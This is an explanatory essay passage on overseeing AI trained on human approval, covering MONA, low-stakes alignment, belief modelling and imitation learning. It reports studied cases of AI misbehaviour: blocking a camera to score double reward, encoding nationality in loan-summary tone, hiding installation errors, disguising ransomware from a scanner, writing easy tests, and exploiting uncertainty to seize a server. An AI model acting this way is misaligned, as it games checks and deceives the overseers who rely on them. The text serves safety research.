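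Forecasting what reviewers would believe does not correct for their blind spots. A forecast that 95% of reviewers would approve some code can be accurate even when the code is faulty. Forecasting an opinion can also lead more people to adopt it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use predictive models without first extracting their latent knowledge. In one example, a model forecasts that share prices will fall, its readers sell, and prices fall. Similarly, a report that most engineers would approve a design could persuade undecided engineers to approve it, which would make the simulator look very accurate.

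### Keeping its approval out of the search

A company can avoid selection pressure by having people write the plans and consulting the simulator once about each. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that using the SmartVault's predictor to choose plans probably requires some access to its latent knowledge, but that the predictor has other possible uses. For example, it could predict what a researcher who starts a project today will have written in a year.

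This rule is easy to break by accident. An engineer who keeps rewriting a rejected plan until it passes is searching by hand, and so is a team that asks for 20 designs and builds the one with the highest score. A company could record the number of attempts beside each approval, so that readers can see whether a plan passed on the first try or the fortieth.

Without search, the simulator still approves any plan its human evaluators would wrongly approve, but nothing selects for such plans. Giving up search is a serious loss, because a machine finds better plans than people do by searching through many of them.

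### Plans that people can follow

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a compromise in which a machine still learns from approval, but only learns plans whose purpose people can see. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn rewards, adjusts each action to increase the total reward from then on. An early action can therefore pay off by setting up a later trick that nobody expected. MONA trains each action only on its own score:

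score = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the consequences. The AI gets no extra reward for blocking a camera in order to cheat later unless the overseer thinks blocking it is a good idea.

One of the three experiments resembles a tiny SmartVault. An agent on a grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for a double reward.

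In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made each decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had an "extremely low margin". With MONA, it scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

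The overseer's estimates should depend on whether an action seems good to a person, so a human simulator could supply them with little human effort. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce the estimates, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer scores an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
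| Predicts how useful it will be if the AI continues | The AI can still win approval with a single misleading action |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a trick will earn a high reward, without saying that it is a trick |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | The AI can steer the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
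| Lets the AI finish the task and uses the real result | The incentives are the same as in ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases. They also showed how a score based on results can fail. When they scored each loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but not for those that need only one, such as flattering a user or making a false claim that the overseer believes. Shorter steps are easier to check, though nobody knows how short they would have to be for a strongly superhuman model.

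Training with MONA also means losing good plans that people can't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

### Small, visible and reversible mistakes

A company could instead accept that the simulator will make mistakes and use it only where they do little damage. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of

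ρ × k × √T

Here, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a decision can cost at most £10 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. If we ignore the constant, the limit on the total loss is £100,000 for 10,000 decisions, or £10 each. For a million decisions it is £1 million, or £1 each. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

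But the argument assumes the developers are training the system towards the right objective. If nobody notices that a decision was bad, retraining on human judgments reinforces it. Christiano set up the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he thinks solving that problem probably requires something like knowing what the model knows.

Mistakes therefore have to be visible as well as small. A simulated editor can safely choose headlines for a shop's newsletter, because the shop will soon notice poor sales and can correct a bad choice in the next issue. A simulated doctor who recommends a slightly harmful dose to thousands of patients is more dangerous. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

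One reader of the post later argued that existing techniques were good enough to consider low-stakes alignment solved. That is plausible for tasks whose results people can judge, but the argument is much weaker for a model whose evaluators all miss the same errors.

Somebody also has to know in advance which actions are low-risk. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a data centre's workload and can take any action within fixed safe limits. They think this approach works mainly in well-understood settings where there are few ways to bring about a given outcome. The approach also excludes the most valuable uses of a superhuman model, many of which involve large decisions.

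### Checks that don't rely on its opinion

Independent measurements can reveal mistakes that a simulator and its evaluators share, even if they cover only some of the plans. If 10 of 1,000 approved plans are bad, a thorough inspection of 50 chosen at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting 300 raises the chance to about 97%. Inspections take time and money, and they come too late if the first bad plan causes a disaster.

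Developers may want to train the model on the results of these checks, but doing so could make the checks useless. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner detects the malicious code. If the developers use ordinary reinforcement learning to penalise whatever the scanner catches, a capable AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic. A company should therefore keep some of its checks out of training, even though it loses useful feedback.

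It could also require evidence before approving a plan. This evidence should come from the system that proposed the plan, because a simulator can offer only the evidence a person would have thought of. It should also be a claim that could turn out to be wrong, such as a prediction of how far a bridge will bend under a test load. A persuasive explanation isn't enough, and Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an AI explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step tricks more likely.

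The simulator's verdict matters less when people can check the evidence themselves, but as with security tests, a good result rarely shows that nothing else is wrong. Strictly requiring checkable evidence would also rule out many good plans because nobody can produce it for them.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Developers might be able to use mistaken feedback if they knew what the evaluators were thinking. Suppose an evaluator praises a robot for picking up a ball when it has only put its hand in front of the ball. A developer who knows about the mistake can conclude that the evaluator wants the robot to pick up the ball, and reward that instead.

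Lang and colleagues, whose work on partly informed evaluators also described deceptive inflation, worked out when this correction can succeed. Let G be the true value of each course of events to the evaluator. Suppose developers know exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation and how those beliefs affect their choices. Another set of values, G̃, fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when

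G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here, c is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. G′ is a change in the values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever they observe. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for the situations the AI passes through. If zero is the only possible G′, the feedback determines the true goal. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback.

For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was discarding error messages. Suppose, as before, that a success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8, and that the installation has a 50% chance of success. Suppose also that a user who sees a successful installation thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant was discarding errors. The feedback then determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 6 points.

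| | True values | Other values that fit the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Success with normal logging | 6 | 0 |
| Success with errors discarded | 6 | 12 |
| Average value of installing with normal logging | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Average value of installing with errors discarded | −1 | 2 |

A developer who chose the values in the last column would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

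The companion example with NumPy has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these two examples, using a simulated human. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted some ambiguity. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal, provided there is no ambiguity. In another of their examples, some of the goals that fit the feedback led to worse results than making no correction.

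To use the method, developers would have to know what probability the evaluator would assign to every possible course of events after every possible observation. These beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has beliefs about the complete state of a computer.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the task more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works. An evaluator's rating is then

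rating = sum over features of (amount the evaluator believes is present × value of the feature)

The true value uses the same formula, but with the amount that is really present.

Suppose an evaluator wants a program to work and be easy to read. They give 10 points to a program they believe has both qualities and 0 to one they believe has neither. These ratings don't show how much each quality is worth. If they also give 8 points to a program they believe works but is hard to read, then working must be worth 8 points and readability 2. The evaluator would have given 10 points to a readable program they wrongly believed worked, but the developer can now correct that score to 2.

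Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to settle every such question. Nobody has a full list of the features people use, but they show that a broader model can replace the exact one as long as it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the exact model allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

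To correct the score from 10 to 2, however, the developer must know that the program doesn't work. Modelling people's beliefs can show what they want, but the developer needs another way to find out what really happened. In the SmartVault, the reporter fails to provide that information. A human simulator could still help show what people want, because it is best at predicting what evaluators believe.

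### The case for imitation

The strongest defence of imitation is that a system doing only what a trusted person would do is about as dangerous as that person. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this argument to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, so training it to imitate humans better makes that behaviour less likely.

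*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) suggests that an imitator might learn a slightly wrong version of human planning, for example by missing the limit on how far ahead people plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from the unlimited kind. They also consider whether an imitator could pursue its own goals while pretending to imitate people during training. They think training would probably gradually remove the part with its own goals, since it doesn't improve the imitation, but they admit that this argument is not conclusive.

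*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the defence some mathematical support. The imitator it describes uses several models of the person it is copying, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. For example, if one model gives a 90% chance that the person would approve a request and a 10% chance that they would refuse, and another gives 70% and 30%, the imitator approves with probability 70%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%.

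The paper proves that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. In a small simulation of a travel agency with fussy clients, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. But the proof assumes that the models the imitator considers include the true description of the person, which is rarely realistic. It also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it. That assumption fails if people trust an AI's approval more than a colleague's, as some experiments suggest they do.

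People can also be dangerous in circumstances they have never faced, as a commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* pointed out. A faithful imitation would be dangerous in the same circumstances.

Even if the defence succeeds, it applies to an AI that imitates a person's *actions*, whereas the simulator in the SmartVault imitates a person's *verdicts* on plans that a machine has found. An AI that imitates a chemist's actions can make only what a chemist could make, but one that imitates the chemist's verdicts can approve any recipe whose danger the chemist would miss, including recipes that no chemist could have invented. No human has ever taken over the world, which is good evidence about what people do but very weak evidence about which plans they would fail to reject, because nobody has ever had to judge plans from a superhuman planner.

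Adding a search for reward can undermine even an imitation of actions. Developers often start with a model that imitates people, then train it to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this penalty may fail. Suppose the trusted person would never seize control of a server. If developers measured the penalty against the person's real behaviour, it would be infinite. But an imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't be sure what the person would do. If it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the person would seize control and keep it, the total penalty for doing so is at most

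log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

however long the behaviour lasts. A large enough reward can easily outweigh this. More examples of the person's behaviour help only very slowly, because new kinds of situation keep arising. The researchers also trained a real language model for reward and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty in this way, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure would avoid the problem, but the ideal version requires too much computation to build.

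### What the limits cost

A developer who follows all this advice gives up much of the benefit of a superhuman model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) contrasts an imitator, which mostly acts as its mentor would, with a cautious agent that might do significantly better than some mentors. The argument for this advantage is mostly informal, but it identifies a possible benefit that pure imitation lacks.

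A human simulator could still be quite capable. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful use of predictive models could safely produce anything that some conceivable group of humans could produce, which might include years of work by an excellent research team. They argue that asking for more becomes unsafe, because if no human could have written the requested work, a good predictor will infer that an AI wrote it and imitate that AI.

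Measured reward can also exaggerate how much performance a safer training method gives up. In the third MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model earned a higher measured reward by writing tests that were easy to pass, but with MONA it wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. A company that compared only the measured rewards would have chosen the worse system and thought that safety reduced performance.

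But rejecting strange plans means losing the good ones too. Suppose one company builds only batteries its engineers understand, while a rival builds whatever a simulated engineer approves. If most of the strange designs work, the rival will sell better batteries. If some of them catch fire after two years, the cautious company will have been right, but it may already be out of business.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of January 2025, because the risks were still limited and better monitoring would probably be enough. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable. Later coding agents cheated at rates that suggest such cases are now more common.

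Regulation could reduce the disadvantage by holding competitors to the same limits. Cohen and Hutter recommend restricting AI agents that plan over the long term while treating imitators more leniently. A planner that searches for plans that a simulated human would approve contains an imitator, but such a rule should treat it as a planner.
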